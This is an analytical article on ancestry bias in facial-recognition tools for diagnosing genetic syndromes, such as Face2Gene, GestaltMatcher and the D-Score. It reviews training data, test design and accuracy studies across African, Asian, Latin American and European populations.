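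Upslanting eyes are a classic sign of Down syndrome but are also common among healthy East Asians. That may be why Kruszka and colleagues found only four facial measurements that distinguished Asians with Down syndrome from healthy Asians, compared with seven for Africans and eight for Europeans. A smaller sample would also reduce the number of significant measurements. Only two, the angles at the inner corner of the eye and at the wing of the nose, were significant in all three groups.

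Ancestry also affects which facial features help doctors tell two syndromes apart. Porras and colleagues looked for measurements that distinguish Noonan from Williams-Beuren syndrome. A wider mouth and a thicker lower lip pointed to Williams-Beuren in all four ancestry groups. Wider-set eyes pointed to Noonan in the African, European and Latin American groups but not in the Asian group, and the slant of the eyes did not help distinguish the two syndromes in the African group.

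### Why the classifiers did well almost everywhere

Kruszka's team also trained classifiers to tell patients from unaffected people. For the first four syndromes in the table below, they used support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two sets of points. The Turner syndrome study used Face2Gene's technology instead.

| Syndrome | Patients, controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
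| Down | 129, 132 | sensitivity 96%, specificity 92%, all groups together |
| 22q11.2 deletion | 156, 156 | sensitivity and specificity above 96% in every group |
| Noonan | 161, 161 | sensitivity at least 94% and specificity at least 90% in every group |
| Williams-Beuren | 286, 286 | accuracy 96% African, 92% Asian, 92% European, 93% Latin American |
| Turner | 108, 111 | AUC 0.78 African, 0.96 Asian, 0.92 European, 0.89 Latin American |

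Most of these figures are high, but the task was much easier than Face2Gene's usual one. The classifier only had to distinguish people with one syndrome from healthy people, whereas a doctor usually has many possible syndromes in mind, or none. Kruszka and Tekendo-Ngongang concede that two-way tests do not fit most clinical situations.

The choice of controls can greatly affect a classifier's measured accuracy. *Review on Facial-Recognition-Based Applications in Disease Diagnosis* (Qiang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder that makes the face round. It was 91.7% accurate in a first study. The researchers then chose controls of similar weight whom doctors had suspected of having the syndrome. These controls were much more like the people a clinic would test, and accuracy fell to 61% in women and 67% in men.

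Kruszka's team used leave-one-out testing. They trained the classifier on everyone except one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each person in the collection. Each training set still included people from the same group as the person being tested, and often from the same clinic, so the method cannot show how the software would perform on a population missing from its training data. The team also chose the number of features that gave the best score in this same test, which probably inflated the results somewhat.

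The source of the photographs may also be a problem. The patients' pictures came from clinics in many countries and from medical journals, while those of the healthy people came from an existing database. Texture features are sensitive to shadows and contrast, so a classifier could partly have learned to recognize the source of a picture. This shortcut would raise its accuracy in leave-one-out testing. Nobody has shown that this happened, but testing the classifier on new photographs of patients and healthy people taken with the same camera would show whether it did.

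The samples were also small. DeepGestalt's developers list 129 training samples for Down syndrome and 156 for 22q11.2 deletion in a table of earlier work, matching the patient numbers in Kruszka's studies. The groups for each ancestry were smaller still. The 96% sensitivity for Africans with Williams-Beuren syndrome means that 27 of 28 patients were correctly identified, so the true figure could be as low as 82%.

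Kruszka and colleagues also report that separate classifiers for each group were significantly more accurate than a single classifier for everyone, which was 90% accurate (Porras and colleagues later made a similar comparison for Noonan against Williams-Beuren syndrome). For the 56 African photographs, the difference between 90% and 96% is three or four pictures. If the single classifier was about as accurate for Africans as for everyone else, chance could easily explain a gap that small, despite the reported *p*-value of less than 0.001.

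Turner syndrome, in which girls lack all or part of the second X chromosome, is the exception to the high scores. Kruszka, Addissie and colleagues (2020), in *Turner syndrome in diverse populations*, had only 17 African patients and suggest that this may partly explain the low AUC of 0.78. But they note that sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because the score was lower for the Latin American group than for the slightly smaller Asian one. The ancestry gap also looks different depending on the test. When Face2Gene ranked Turner syndrome against 301 other syndromes for the same patients, the correct diagnosis was in the top five for 68% of African patients and 61% of European ones, and the differences between groups were not significant.

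The African result does not appear in the later review of diverse populations by Kruszka and Tekendo-Ngongang. They list one AUC per comparison, including 0.91 for Turner patients against unaffected people, and conclude that accuracy is outstanding across diverse populations because every value is above 0.9. The 0.91 is an average for all Turner patients, so it does not show the lower result for African patients, the smallest group. That result, 0.78, would rank below excellent on the scale they use.

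Even with these weaknesses, the series makes it less likely that Face2Gene's ancestry gap exists because African or Asian patients with these syndromes look just like healthy people from the same populations. If they did, no classifier could have separated the two groups so well, unless it relied almost entirely on the source of the pictures. For the more common syndromes, the face probably contains usable signs in every group studied. It is less clear whether those signs are enough to pick one syndrome out of hundreds. Of the five studies in the table, only the one on Turner syndrome tested this, and Face2Gene's top five suggestions left out the right syndrome for 28% of the patients.

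### How African and European clinicians rated the same children

Doctors may also differ in what they consider unusual. "Even experienced clinicians have difficulty diagnosing genetic syndromes in non-European populations," Kruszka said in an NHGRI announcement of the 22q11.2 study. Lumaka and colleagues ran a related test before they retrained Face2Gene on African patients. They photographed 127 young people with intellectual disability at clinics and special schools in Kinshasa. Ten experienced clinicians, five from Africa and five from Europe, then rated each face as normal (0), uncertain (1) or clearly dysmorphic (2).

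Each group gave 635 ratings. The African clinicians chose "clearly dysmorphic" 290 times and the Europeans 222 times, while "normal" was the choice 185 and 296 times. Agreement between the groups was low, with a kappa of 0.29. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each group used each score, the groups would agree on about 34% of ratings by chance. A kappa of 0.29 therefore means they agreed on roughly 53%.

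Lumaka and colleagues conclude that the European clinicians were less able to recognize dysmorphic features in Africans, which is more than the data show. No independent standard established which faces were dysmorphic, so the group with more positive ratings was not necessarily right. The closest substitute was the number of minor facial anomalies that two team members had counted when they examined the patients. Both groups' ratings correlated with this count almost equally well (0.41 for the African raters and 0.42 for the Europeans). This suggests that the Europeans ranked the faces about as well but had a higher threshold for calling one dysmorphic.

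It is also uncertain whether the difference had to do with the clinicians' continents. Two of the African clinicians chose "clearly dysmorphic" 40 and 41 times, less often than three of the Europeans. A *t*-test on the ten clinicians' total scores gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, so another ten clinicians might not show the same gap. Lumaka and colleagues do not report a kappa for clinicians from the same continent, which would give a baseline for how much clinicians disagree.

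The direction of the difference is also odd, because if the Europeans had simply applied European norms, they should have found more African faces unusual, not fewer. Perhaps they knew that their norms did not fit and dismissed real anomalies as ordinary African features. Or perhaps the African clinicians would have given higher scores to faces from anywhere. Lumaka and colleagues suggest having both groups rate European children, which would help to separate these explanations, but they did not run this test. Their study also included no unaffected children, so it cannot show which group would raise more false alarms.

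### What this means for labels supplied by doctors

A diagnosis usually starts with a doctor's suspicion. If a doctor takes a child's features for ordinary variation and orders no test, the child never enters a training set as a patient. This may happen more often in some populations than in others. *Chromosome 22q11.2 deletion syndrome in African-American patients* (Veerapandiyan, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues, 2011) cites an earlier report that the syndrome is underdiagnosed in African Americans. Requiring molecular confirmation keeps wrong diagnoses out of a training set but does not make up for missing patients who were never tested.

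The patients in the collection are probably the more obvious cases. Kruszka and colleagues expect they missed milder cases of Williams-Beuren syndrome, because people with severe features or heart disease are more likely to seek care. If this selection is stronger where geneticists are scarce, the African patients in a collection will have more pronounced features than African patients in general. Software trained on them may miss milder cases, and a test on patients from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

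Diagnostic labels also depend more on doctors' judgment in some groups than in others. In the Williams-Beuren study, all of the Latin American patients in the clinical comparison had a molecular diagnosis, but only six of the eight African patients did. Even specialists can find it hard to diagnose a syndrome from the face alone. In *Accuracy in identification of patients with 22q11.2 deletion by likely care providers*, 32 surgeons, geneticists and speech pathologists tried to tell from photographs who had the deletion. When they gave a clear answer, they did no better than chance.

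The D-Score needs faces labeled as dysmorphic or not, and a DNA test cannot supply that label because a patient with a genetic disorder may have an ordinary face. If developers took the labels from Lumaka's clinicians, 46% of the African group's ratings would be "clearly dysmorphic", compared with 35% of the European group's ratings of the same photographs. Software trained on the African ratings would probably flag more Congolese children than software trained on the European ones, and each version would look more accurate when tested against the opinions of the doctors who had supplied its labels.

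## Whose faces the systems were trained and tested on

A photograph can enter a training set only after a doctor has diagnosed the patient and someone has shared the picture. DeepGestalt's photographs came mostly from doctors who used Face2Gene. The Register (2019), a technology news site, also lists public medical reference libraries as a source.

The developers' two papers give different sizes for the training set. Gurovich and colleagues report 26,190 images in the 2018 preprint, while the supplement to the 2019 journal version lists 17,106 images of 10,953 people. The later figure is smaller, so growth of the database can't explain the difference. Both versions cover 216 syndromes and use a test set of 502 images.

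### DeepGestalt's patients

The supplement also shows how Gurovich and colleagues classified these people by ethnicity. The table below gives the shares for the training set, the clinical test behind the 91% figure, and a second test on photographs from medical publications. From the third row down, the percentages exclude people with no recorded ethnicity.

| | Training | Clinical test | Publication test |
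|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,953 | 375 | 320 |
| Ethnicity not reported | 41% | 65% | 6% |
| "Caucasian" | 74% | 78% | 96% |
| African or African American | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Asian or Chinese | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Hispanic or Arab | 8% | 17% | under 1% |

The training set covered 216 syndromes and included 183 people listed as African and 303 listed as African American, a combined average of about two per syndrome. At least 33 syndromes therefore had no patient listed as African. The number is probably much higher because patients cluster in the more common syndromes, though some of the people with no recorded ethnicity may also be African.

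The photographs on which DeepGestalt outperformed specialists were no more varied. In the Cornelia de Lange test, 28 of 32 people were "Caucasian", and in the Angelman test 20 of 24 were, with nobody listed as African. Qiang and colleagues describe several classifiers for Down syndrome that researchers had trained and tested only on "Caucasians".

### Why the 91% test could not show the fault

Gurovich and colleagues built the clinical test from all diagnosed cases of supported syndromes that users had uploaded within a certain period. They dropped low-resolution images, duplicates, images already in the training set, and images in which the software found no frontal face. The remaining 502 images covered 92 syndromes, so 124 supported syndromes had no test case. Two thirds of the 92 had five images or fewer.

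The preprint calls this set external and representative. The set represents Face2Gene's uploads, but even a much larger sample of those uploads would leave out patients from clinics that never used Face2Gene.

The clinical test included two people listed as African and none listed as African American. If each had one photograph, getting both wrong instead of both right would have lowered the overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A separate score for these two people would also have been weak evidence, because software that recognized only half of all African patients would still get both right a quarter of the time.

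A useful test could be fairly small. With 22 African patients, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a drop in accuracy from 91% to 71% about four times in five. Recruiting those patients deliberately would be far cheaper than relying on a random sample, which would need over 4,000 people to include 22 Africans at the rate of two in 375. It would need about 1,400 if Africans were as common among the people with no recorded ethnicity as among the others.

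Two details of the procedure may have made the results look better than they were. The test excluded photographs in which the face detector failed instead of counting them as errors, which would hide a higher failure rate in some groups. The developers also describe removing images that were in the training set, but do not mention removing other images of the same patients. The test could therefore have included a second photograph of a training patient, and the network might have recognized the person as well as the syndrome.

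In their preprint, Gurovich and colleagues list "ethnic differences", limited data and subtle facial patterns among the reasons why recognizing syndromes is hard. They report accuracy separately for the eyes, the nose and four other facial regions, but not for any ancestry group.

Outside researchers had the same shortage of patients. *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)* describes a method for distinguishing people with a syndrome from people without one. The method seemed to help more with photographs of White people than with photographs of others. The researchers attribute this to the small number of non-White people in their sample. They may be right, but a sample that small can't rule out a real difference.

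### GMDB and its micro-publications

GMDB, the collection used to train GestaltMatcher, is more varied. *GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 10,980 frontal images of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders. Ancestry is unknown for 16% of patients. Of the rest, 67% are European, 19% Asian, 7% African and 7% from other groups. That makes roughly 490 African patients, still fewer than one per disorder on average.

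The African share of patients appears to have grown, and the European share to have fallen slightly, since the previous version of Lesmann and colleagues' paper. That version lists 59% of patients as European, lower than in the current version, but its percentages add up to 86%, probably because the total includes patients of unknown ancestry. Without those patients, the earlier shares would be 69% European, 20% Asian, 5% African and 7% other.

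More than 80% of the cases with sub-Saharan ancestry came from what the database calls micro-publications. A doctor uploads a patient's photographs with the diagnosis, the genetic change and a list of features, and can then obtain a DOI, the permanent identifier that journal articles carry. The case gets a public page with a title and abstract that other researchers can cite, so the doctor receives some of the credit a journal article would bring. The photographs stay behind a login. Images of over 40% of the African patients had not previously been published in a journal.

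In a test set of 882 images, only six disorders had both African and European patients, which leaves little basis for a fair comparison of accuracy between the two groups.

The May 2026 release of the database, which Hustinx and colleagues used, contains 15,381 images of 11,548 patients. It has 38% more patients than the 2024 version, so the ancestry shares may have changed. A disorder found mainly in populations that supply few photographs is less likely to reach the seven patients needed for training. If it doesn't reach seven, it will be available only through the gallery.

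### How the skew arises and sustains itself

About 90% of births occur in non-European regions, according to Lesmann and colleagues, yet two thirds of GMDB's patients with known ancestry are European. One reason is that many affected children are never diagnosed. Diagnosis usually requires a specialist and a DNA test, and *Hierarchical Classification via Cascading Feature Elimination* (2026) notes that these tests are not available everywhere and can be slow and expensive.

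GMDB's entries include a molecularly confirmed diagnosis, which excludes patients whose clinics have no access to a laboratory. Stricter labeling standards can therefore make the ancestry mix less representative unless someone also pays for testing.

The next obstacle is publication. GMDB's curators collected cases from 2,224 scientific publications, so any skew in medical journals passed into the database. Lesmann and colleagues point out that some journals don't allow patient photographs, that doctors get little credit for depositing data elsewhere, and that non-European populations are underrepresented in diagnostic atlases. Many clinical photographs are also behind paywalls, so doctors in developing countries often cannot see them. They then have fewer examples to learn from, which makes later diagnoses harder.

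Families must also agree to share a recognizable picture, usually of a child. GMDB lets them sign a consent form online and withdraw consent later, but in 2024 the form was available only in German and English.

Even a published photograph may be of little use for studying ancestry. *Approximating facial expression effects on diagnostic accuracy via generative AI* describes a search for public photographs of patients from diverse backgrounds. Sources did not always give a patient's ancestry, and the researchers did not want to guess it from the face.

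Software trained on such a collection could add to the skew. Suppose two populations have equal numbers of affected children, but every affected child in population A sees a geneticist and only one in five in population B does. Suppose also that doctors test for a syndrome only if the software suggests it, which happens for 90% of the affected children they see in A and 60% in B. There are then 12 new diagnoses in B for every 90 in A, so B supplies about 12% of the new photographs. If the software worked equally well in both populations, B would supply about 17%. In this example, the software makes the imbalance worse, but most of the imbalance arises because fewer affected children in B see a geneticist.

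The loop is weaker where doctors can order broad DNA tests without first settling on a syndrome. Lesmann and colleagues describe a patient of Gambian and European descent with a form of Noonan syndrome. The syndrome typically makes the eyes wide-set and downslanting, but this patient's were close together and slanted upwards, and the doctor ruled it out. Exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of all genes, later showed that the patient had it. The patient's photographs are now in GMDB as an example of how the syndrome can look. In a clinic without sequencing, the doctor's first judgment would probably have stood, and GMDB would not have gained these photographs, which show the kind of face it most needed.

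### The faces used for pretraining

Both systems learned to distinguish individuals in ordinary photographs before training on patients, and those photo collections have their own ancestry mix. DeepGestalt used CASIA-WebFace. *GestaltMML* also lists VGG2, Glint360K and two versions of MS1M for newer versions of GestaltMatcher. Gurovich and colleagues give the number of photographs and people in CASIA-WebFace but not the ancestry of those people.

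A skew in these collections could plausibly carry over to syndrome recognition. A network trained to identify people in a mostly European collection benefits most from learning features that differ among Europeans. It may learn less about features that differ mainly among Africans and so represent African faces too similarly, which would make their syndromes harder to tell apart later.

Training on patient photographs might undo some of this. DeepGestalt's regional networks went through the identity photographs 50 times and then through the patient photographs 500 times. Such training can correct less in GestaltMatcher, because one of its three networks never trains on patient photographs.

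To measure how ancestry imbalance in pretraining affects syndrome recognition, researchers could pretrain two copies of a network on face-identity datasets of the same size but with different ancestry mixes, then train both on the same patients. Lesmann and colleagues varied the patient photographs instead, so their experiments cannot isolate the influence of pretraining. It is reasonable to suspect that bias from pretraining carries over into syndrome recognition, but confirming this would require such a comparison.

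### Who can check the data

Outsiders can examine little of DeepGestalt's training data because the Face2Gene images are not publicly available. The people who tested the software had ties to its developer, FDNA. Five of the preprint's eleven authors worked for the company and four advised it.

More of the data from the publication test is public. For each photograph, the supplement gives a link, the syndrome and where DeepGestalt ranked that syndrome among its suggestions. Anyone with access to the photographs could sort these results by ancestry, but the set includes only five people listed as African or African American.

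Doctors can also test Face2Gene on photos of their own patients. This can reveal a gap in accuracy, but finding its cause is much harder without knowing which patients' photos the network was trained on.

GMDB shares its photographs with researchers who have ethics approval, submit a proposal and sign a data-use agreement. An advisory board decides on each request. Other teams have used this access to examine the data. *GestaltMML* reports that 65% of the patients in one version were under five years old, a skew that could matter as much as ancestry. *FaceKit* (2026) describes a tool for measuring faces that its developers applied to 4,559 GMDB images from 50 disorders.

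Reusing shared photographs can also give a model new shortcuts. *Computer-based facial recognition as an assisting diagnostic tool* describes a model from a hospital in Guangdong, China. All 796 healthy children came from the hospital, but 155 of the 233 patients with Noonan syndrome came from GMDB and medical journals. If many of those 155 were European, the model could partly separate patients from healthy children by ancestry. A test using only the hospital's own patients and healthy children would avoid this problem.

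Open data also do not guarantee an independent test. Hustinx and colleagues know of no other large, accessible database of this kind, and they acknowledge that their own results lack external validation for this reason. Researchers therefore tend to train on one part of GMDB and test on another, so a population missing from GMDB will be missing from both the training and the test data.

Publishing the photographs freely could expose patients' identities, because a face can be recognized without a name and a rare diagnosis narrows the search. Lesmann and colleagues also report that patients and parents are more willing to share images with a restricted database than with an open-access journal, so full openness might make the database smaller and less diverse. Some GMDB patients allow only the GestaltMatcher team to use their images, so outsiders cannot audit them.

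*Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) proposes federated learning as an alternative to a central database. Each hospital trains the model on its own photographs and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so hospitals that can't send photographs abroad could take part. But no auditor could inspect the whole collection, so every hospital would have to record ancestry in the same way and report its results by ancestry group.

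Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding summary figures. Gurovich and colleagues published the number of people in each ethnic group without showing their faces, and could have added the number of correct answers to the same table. If such figures might have revealed something about individual patients in very small groups, the researchers could have stated that the test included too few African patients to measure accuracy for them. That would have been a useful warning to doctors.

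## Accuracy studies outside European populations

The lowest accuracy figures for patients with a mix of syndromes come from Africa. In *Evaluating the accuracy of Face2Gene phenotyping tools in South African children*, McDonald, Bruwer and colleagues (2026) analyzed photographs of 301 children, 212 with a neurodevelopmental disorder such as intellectual disability or autism and 89 unaffected. Only 36 of the 212 had a molecular diagnosis that could be used to check the software. Face2Gene ranked the correct condition first for 19% of those 36 and among the first ten for 34%. When McDonald and colleagues counted only conditions in DeepGestalt's training set, the figures rose to 33% and 61%, compared with the top-10 accuracy of 91% that the developers had reported.

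These percentages are based on very few children. They are consistent with 6 and 11 correct answers among 32 children, 18 of whom had a supported condition. That would mean four of the 36 children dropped out of the analysis, perhaps because the software could not process their photographs. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies compatible with a result, runs from 36% to 83% for 11 out of 18 and from 13% to 59% for 6 out of 18.

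### Missing syndromes or unfamiliar faces?

On these counts, 14 of the 32 children had a condition that DeepGestalt cannot name, so it would have failed them whatever their ancestry. Overall accuracy is the share of children with a supported condition multiplied by the accuracy among those children:

56% × 61% = 34%

If the software had recognized supported syndromes as well as the developers reported, the result would have been 56% × 91% = 51%. By this calculation, missing syndromes lowered the headline figure by 40 points, and poorer recognition of supported syndromes lowered it by another 17. The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the drop in recognition from 91% to 61% is counted first, it accounts for 30 points and missing syndromes account for 27. In either order, missing syndromes account for roughly half of the gap or more.

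Ancestry might explain some of the rest, but 91% is a doubtful basis for comparison. *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, a benchmark from Berlin, tested one version of DeepGestalt on thousands of photographs outside its training set. Top-10 accuracy was 79% averaged over 110 syndromes, and 91% on a smaller set of published photographs covering 17 syndromes. The South African interval includes 79% but excludes 91%.

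The studies also selected children differently. McDonald and colleagues studied children with developmental problems, whether or not their faces looked unusual. The developers' test used photographs that doctors had chosen to upload, presumably often because they had noticed something about the face. The tool might also score well below 91% on European children recruited the way the South African children were.

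McDonald and colleagues also compared the D-Score with clinicians' opinions on which children looked dysmorphic. Its sensitivity was 78% and its specificity 42%. The positive predictive value was only 21%, but the negative predictive value was 91%, and the researchers conclude that the tool is reliable for ruling out dysmorphism. That conclusion seems too generous, because the four figures together imply that clinicians considered only about one child in six dysmorphic. A doctor who ignored the software and called every child unremarkable would have been right about 83% of the time, and a low D-Score raises that only to 91%. The D-Score would have flagged about 61% of the children, and its positive likelihood ratio is 1.3, so a flag only slightly raises the odds that clinicians considered a child dysmorphic.

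The D-Score did much better in the Berlin benchmark (an AUC of 0.86), but on a different task, separating patients from healthy people. The South African reference standard was a clinician's impression, and Lumaka's African and European raters had agreed on such impressions only about half the time.

### A second African cohort

The top-10 figure was almost the same in another cohort. Bresler (2024), in *Predicting Exome Sequencing Outcomes from Phenotypic Data in an African Patient Cohort*, used data on 94 participants in DDD-Africa, a study of people with delayed development. Exome sequencing found a genetic diagnosis for 46% of participants, or about 43 people. Among them, Face2Gene suggested the right syndrome for 46% and ranked it in the top ten for 35% (interval 21% to 51%).

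Bresler calls the performance promising but poorer than in mainly European cohorts. The 35%, like the lower South African figure, appears to include conditions that the software does not support, so the same caution applies. Face2Gene also gave high-scoring suggestions for 39% of the participants in whom sequencing found nothing. Some of these suggestions were probably wrong, but others may have been right, because exome sequencing misses some genetic causes.

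The D-Score indicated a need for further testing in 77–80% of the people with a genetic diagnosis. Bresler nevertheless found that it predicted the sequencing result poorly, presumably because it also flagged many of those without one.

Bresler also tested PredWES, a program that uses a list of clinical features, without a photograph, to estimate how likely sequencing is to find a diagnosis. Sequencing found a diagnosis in 44% of the tenth of participants with the highest PredWES scores, slightly less often than in the whole group. That tenth was only about nine people, so the poor result may be due to chance. If it is not, facial differences cannot explain it, but how clinics recorded features or which patients they enrolled might. Those factors could also have affected Face2Gene.

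*Next generation phenotyping in Nigerian children with Cornelia de Lange syndrome* (2024) describes two patients for whom GestaltMatcher's first suggestion was Cornelia de Lange syndrome. Exome sequencing confirmed the diagnosis in both. The researchers selected people for sequencing because they had high similarity scores. This is a sensible way to use a scarce test, but it means the series cannot show how many Nigerian patients with the syndrome receive low scores.

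### Colombia: measured faces and a European comparison

Echeverry-Quiceno, Candelo and colleagues (2023), in *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases*, ran photographs of European patients through the same software, which the African studies had not done. They also measured the faces of the Colombian participants. The study included 79 unaffected people and 51 patients in Cali, where most people have mixed Indigenous American, African and European ancestry. The patients had one of four conditions: Down syndrome (19), Noonan syndrome (9), Morquio syndrome, an inherited metabolic disease that deforms the skeleton (11), or neurofibromatosis type 1, which often changes the face very little (12).

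The researchers photographed everyone from one meter away with the same camera. A program placed 18 landmarks on each face, giving 153 distances between pairs of landmarks. After correcting for face size, the researchers compared each patient group's average distances with those of the unaffected people and resampled the data 10,000 times to test which differences were reliable. They used the share of distances that differed as a dysmorphology score.

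The score was 65% for Morquio syndrome, 58% for Down syndrome, 48% for Noonan syndrome and 11% for neurofibromatosis. Because the team used 90% intervals, about 10% of the distances should differ by chance alone, so the neurofibromatosis score is close to what chance would produce. The scores for the other three conditions were significantly higher than those from random groups of unaffected Colombians.

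Most of the differences matched textbook descriptions. In Down syndrome, the nose was almost 10% shorter from root to tip. In Morquio syndrome, the distances from the tip of the nose to the base of its wings were 14–19% longer than in unaffected people. The one exception was that Colombians with Down syndrome had wider mouths than unaffected Colombians, unlike patients in European and North American studies. Echeverry-Quiceno and colleagues suggest that this may reflect ancestry, but also that patients may have strained to close their mouths for the camera.

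Age may also explain some of these differences. Although the paper describes the groups as age-matched, the unaffected people were 23.5 years old on average and the patients with Down syndrome were 12.7. Children have shorter noses and midfaces relative to the rest of the face than adults do, so part of the apparent effect of the syndrome could be due to the patients' younger age.

Face2Gene was not consistently more accurate for syndromes with more severe facial changes. It ranked Down syndrome first for all 19 patients with the condition and for all 45 European photographs. For Noonan syndrome, it ranked the correct diagnosis first for 6 of 9 Colombians and all 24 Europeans. The 11 patients with Morquio syndrome had the most altered faces, but the software never ranked their exact form of the disease first. It ranked a disease from the same family first for 4 of them and included the exact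 diagnosis among its top five suggestions for 5. For neurofibromatosis, it ranked the correct diagnosis first for 1 of 12 patients and suggested Noonan syndrome, which affects the same signaling pathway in cells, for 5.

The Morquio result rules out the explanation that the patients' faces were too ordinary to recognize. But it cannot show that ancestry contributed to the errors, because the team found no public photographs of Europeans with the disease for comparison. The software might confuse closely related metabolic diseases just as often in Europeans.

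Noonan syndrome therefore provides the study's main evidence for an ancestry gap. Echeverry-Quiceno and colleagues report that the difference between Colombians and Europeans was not significant (*P* = 0.09) and attribute this to the small sample. Their *P* value probably comes from comparing the similarity scores that Face2Gene displays, since an exact test on the counts (6 of 9 against 24 of 24) gives a *P* of about 0.015, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for that difference.

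A more serious problem is that the European pictures came from earlier publications, and DeepGestalt's training photographs reportedly included public medical reference libraries. If the software had trained on some of these 24 faces, its perfect score would partly reflect memorization. Authors who describe a syndrome's typical face may also choose typical faces to print. The Colombian photographs were new in 2021 and came from whoever attended the clinic.

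At least for Down syndrome, photograph quality would have put the European group at a disadvantage, because its pictures were ordinary snapshots with uncontrolled lighting and pose. Yet the software rated 95.5% of them as highly or very highly similar to its model of the syndrome. It gave 79% of the Colombians the highest rating, but the rest ranged from medium–high down to very low. The spread of ratings differed significantly between the two groups, though the average did not. Echeverry-Quiceno and colleagues observe that the patients with the lowest ratings had features suggesting mixed ancestry, and say that this needs further study. A DNA-based estimate of each patient's ancestry would be a better test than appearance.

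The first suggestion was still correct for all 19 Colombians, so top-1 accuracy would not have shown the change in scores. Examining the scores as well as the ranks can help detect early signs of an ancestry problem.

### Japan, India and Thailand

Face2Gene has done considerably better in Asia. Mishima, Suzuki and colleagues tested it on 74 patients in Japan with 47 syndromes and reported a top-10 accuracy of 85.7% (42 of 49) in *Evaluation of Face2Gene using facial images of patients with congenital dysmorphic syndromes* (2019).

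The software found no face in 4 of the 74 patients' photographs, and 13 to 21 of the other 70 patients had a diagnosis it was not trained on. The researchers give a range, so some cases were evidently hard to classify. The 42 correct answers amount to 57% of all 74 patients, 60% of the 70 with a detected face, 74% of the 57 who remain after leaving out 13 more, and 86% of the 49 who remain after leaving out 21. All four figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. A doctor with a new patient doesn't know whether the software was trained on the patient's syndrome, so 57% is closest to what that doctor would experience.

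*Computer-aided facial analysis as a tool to identify patients with Silver–Russell syndrome* reports that a similar adjustment, excluding unsupported syndromes, raised top-10 accuracy from 57% to 82% in a Canadian study by Marwaha and colleagues. The Japanese results are almost identical, which is hard to reconcile with much lower accuracy for Japanese faces in general.

Some supported syndromes still did not appear in the Japanese patients' lists. Nagasaki University's later grant report, *Clinical Genetics Knowledge Sharing System for Congenital Rare Disease Deep Phenotyping*, gives two possible reasons: there were too few training cases, or racial background has more influence in some syndromes than in others. It also argues that a single faulty gene usually affects the face more than a person's background does. That may well be true of the conspicuous syndromes that dominated early tests,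 but it is less reassuring for syndromes that change the face only slightly.

Narayanan, Ranganath and colleagues (2019), in *Computer-aided Facial Analysis in Diagnosing Dysmorphic Syndromes in Indian Children*, enrolled 51 patients with a proven diagnosis and "recognizable facial dysmorphism". Face2Gene suggested the right syndrome for 37 of them (73%) and ranked it first for 26 (51%). The abstract gives the last figure as 70%, but that is a share of the 37 successes, not of all 51 patients.

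Narayanan and colleagues admitted only patients with recognizable faces, which excluded those on whom the software was most likely to fail. Their patient list still includes some difficult cases. One was a nine-year-old boy with a duplicated piece of chromosome 5, whose doctors had suspected a chromosome disorder but no particular syndrome. The software failed to identify his condition, and it also missed Turner syndrome in a 12-year-old girl. The boy's case provides little evidence about how well the software works on Indian faces, because his doctors could not name the condition from his appearance either.

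According to an online summary, a second Indian study, *The Utility of Face2Gene App for Syndrome Recognition in Indian Children* (Malhotra, Magar and Shelke, 2026), found that the app classified 85% of cases correctly. The improvement on 73% could come from newer software or easier cases.

Studies of this kind usually include only patients, but in *Studying the probabilities of Down syndrome recognition in Thai children*, Vorravanpreecha, Lertboonnum and colleagues (2017) also tested Thai children without Down syndrome. Face2Gene listed the syndrome among its first ten suggestions for 12 of them. The specificity was 89.2%, which implies that about 111 children without the syndrome were tested. The researchers suspect the cause was a database made up mostly of "Caucasians".

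Their suspicion is plausible, given how common upslanting eyes are among healthy East Asians. But the software might raise as many false alarms in Europe, because it always returns a full list of syndromes, and a common syndrome will often be on it. To support their explanation, the researchers would have needed a group of European children without Down syndrome.

### Screening tools trained on other faces

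One possible response to Face2Gene's difficulties is to train a model on local patients. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic syndromes screening by facial recognition technology*, did so at a hospital in Guangdong, China. Their model predicts only whether a child has a genetic syndrome, not which one. They used photographs of 228 patients and 228 healthy children, and tested the model on a fifth of them at a time after training it on others.

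The model was right for 88.6% of the children, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 91%. Five pediatricians who saw each face for ten seconds scored between 62.5% and 79.8%. This suggests that a few hundred photographs from one region can train a useful screening model for patients like those in the training set. However, 160 of the 228 patients had either Williams-Beuren or Noonan syndrome, so the sample was not broad. Hair or clothes were among the regions that influenced the model in 11 patients' photographs, a hint that it had learned some shortcuts. All the participants were East Asian, so the study cannot show whether the model would lose accuracy in other populations, as Face2Gene may have done with East Asian patients.

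Children's National Hospital in Washington announced a screening program in *Machine learning tool detects the risk of genetic syndromes in children*. The program was trained on photographs of 2,800 children from 28 countries and had an average accuracy of 88%. The developers designed the network to allow for normal differences in appearance between populations. They say the tool could reduce health inequality in poorer regions. The hospital has licensed the technology to a company, MGeneRx.

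The children came from 28 countries, a wider range than in any of the other studies, and Children's National Hospital names Morocco, Nigeria, Paraguay and Thailand among them. But the number of countries does not show how many children came from each. If a tenth of the children were African, the model could average 88% with an accuracy of 70% for them and 90% for the others. The announcement does not give accuracy by ancestry group, which a clinic in Lagos would need more than the average. The developers expect to adapt the model to more specific groups as they obtain more data.

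False alarms would be common too. According to the announcement, 8 million of the 140 million babies born each year, or 5.7%, have a serious birth defect of at least partly genetic origin. If the tool could detect all of these conditions from the face, with a sensitivity and specificity of 88% each, only about 31% of its alarms would be correct. A lower specificity in one population would send even more of its healthy children for tests, in places where such tests are often scarce.

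### The studies side by side

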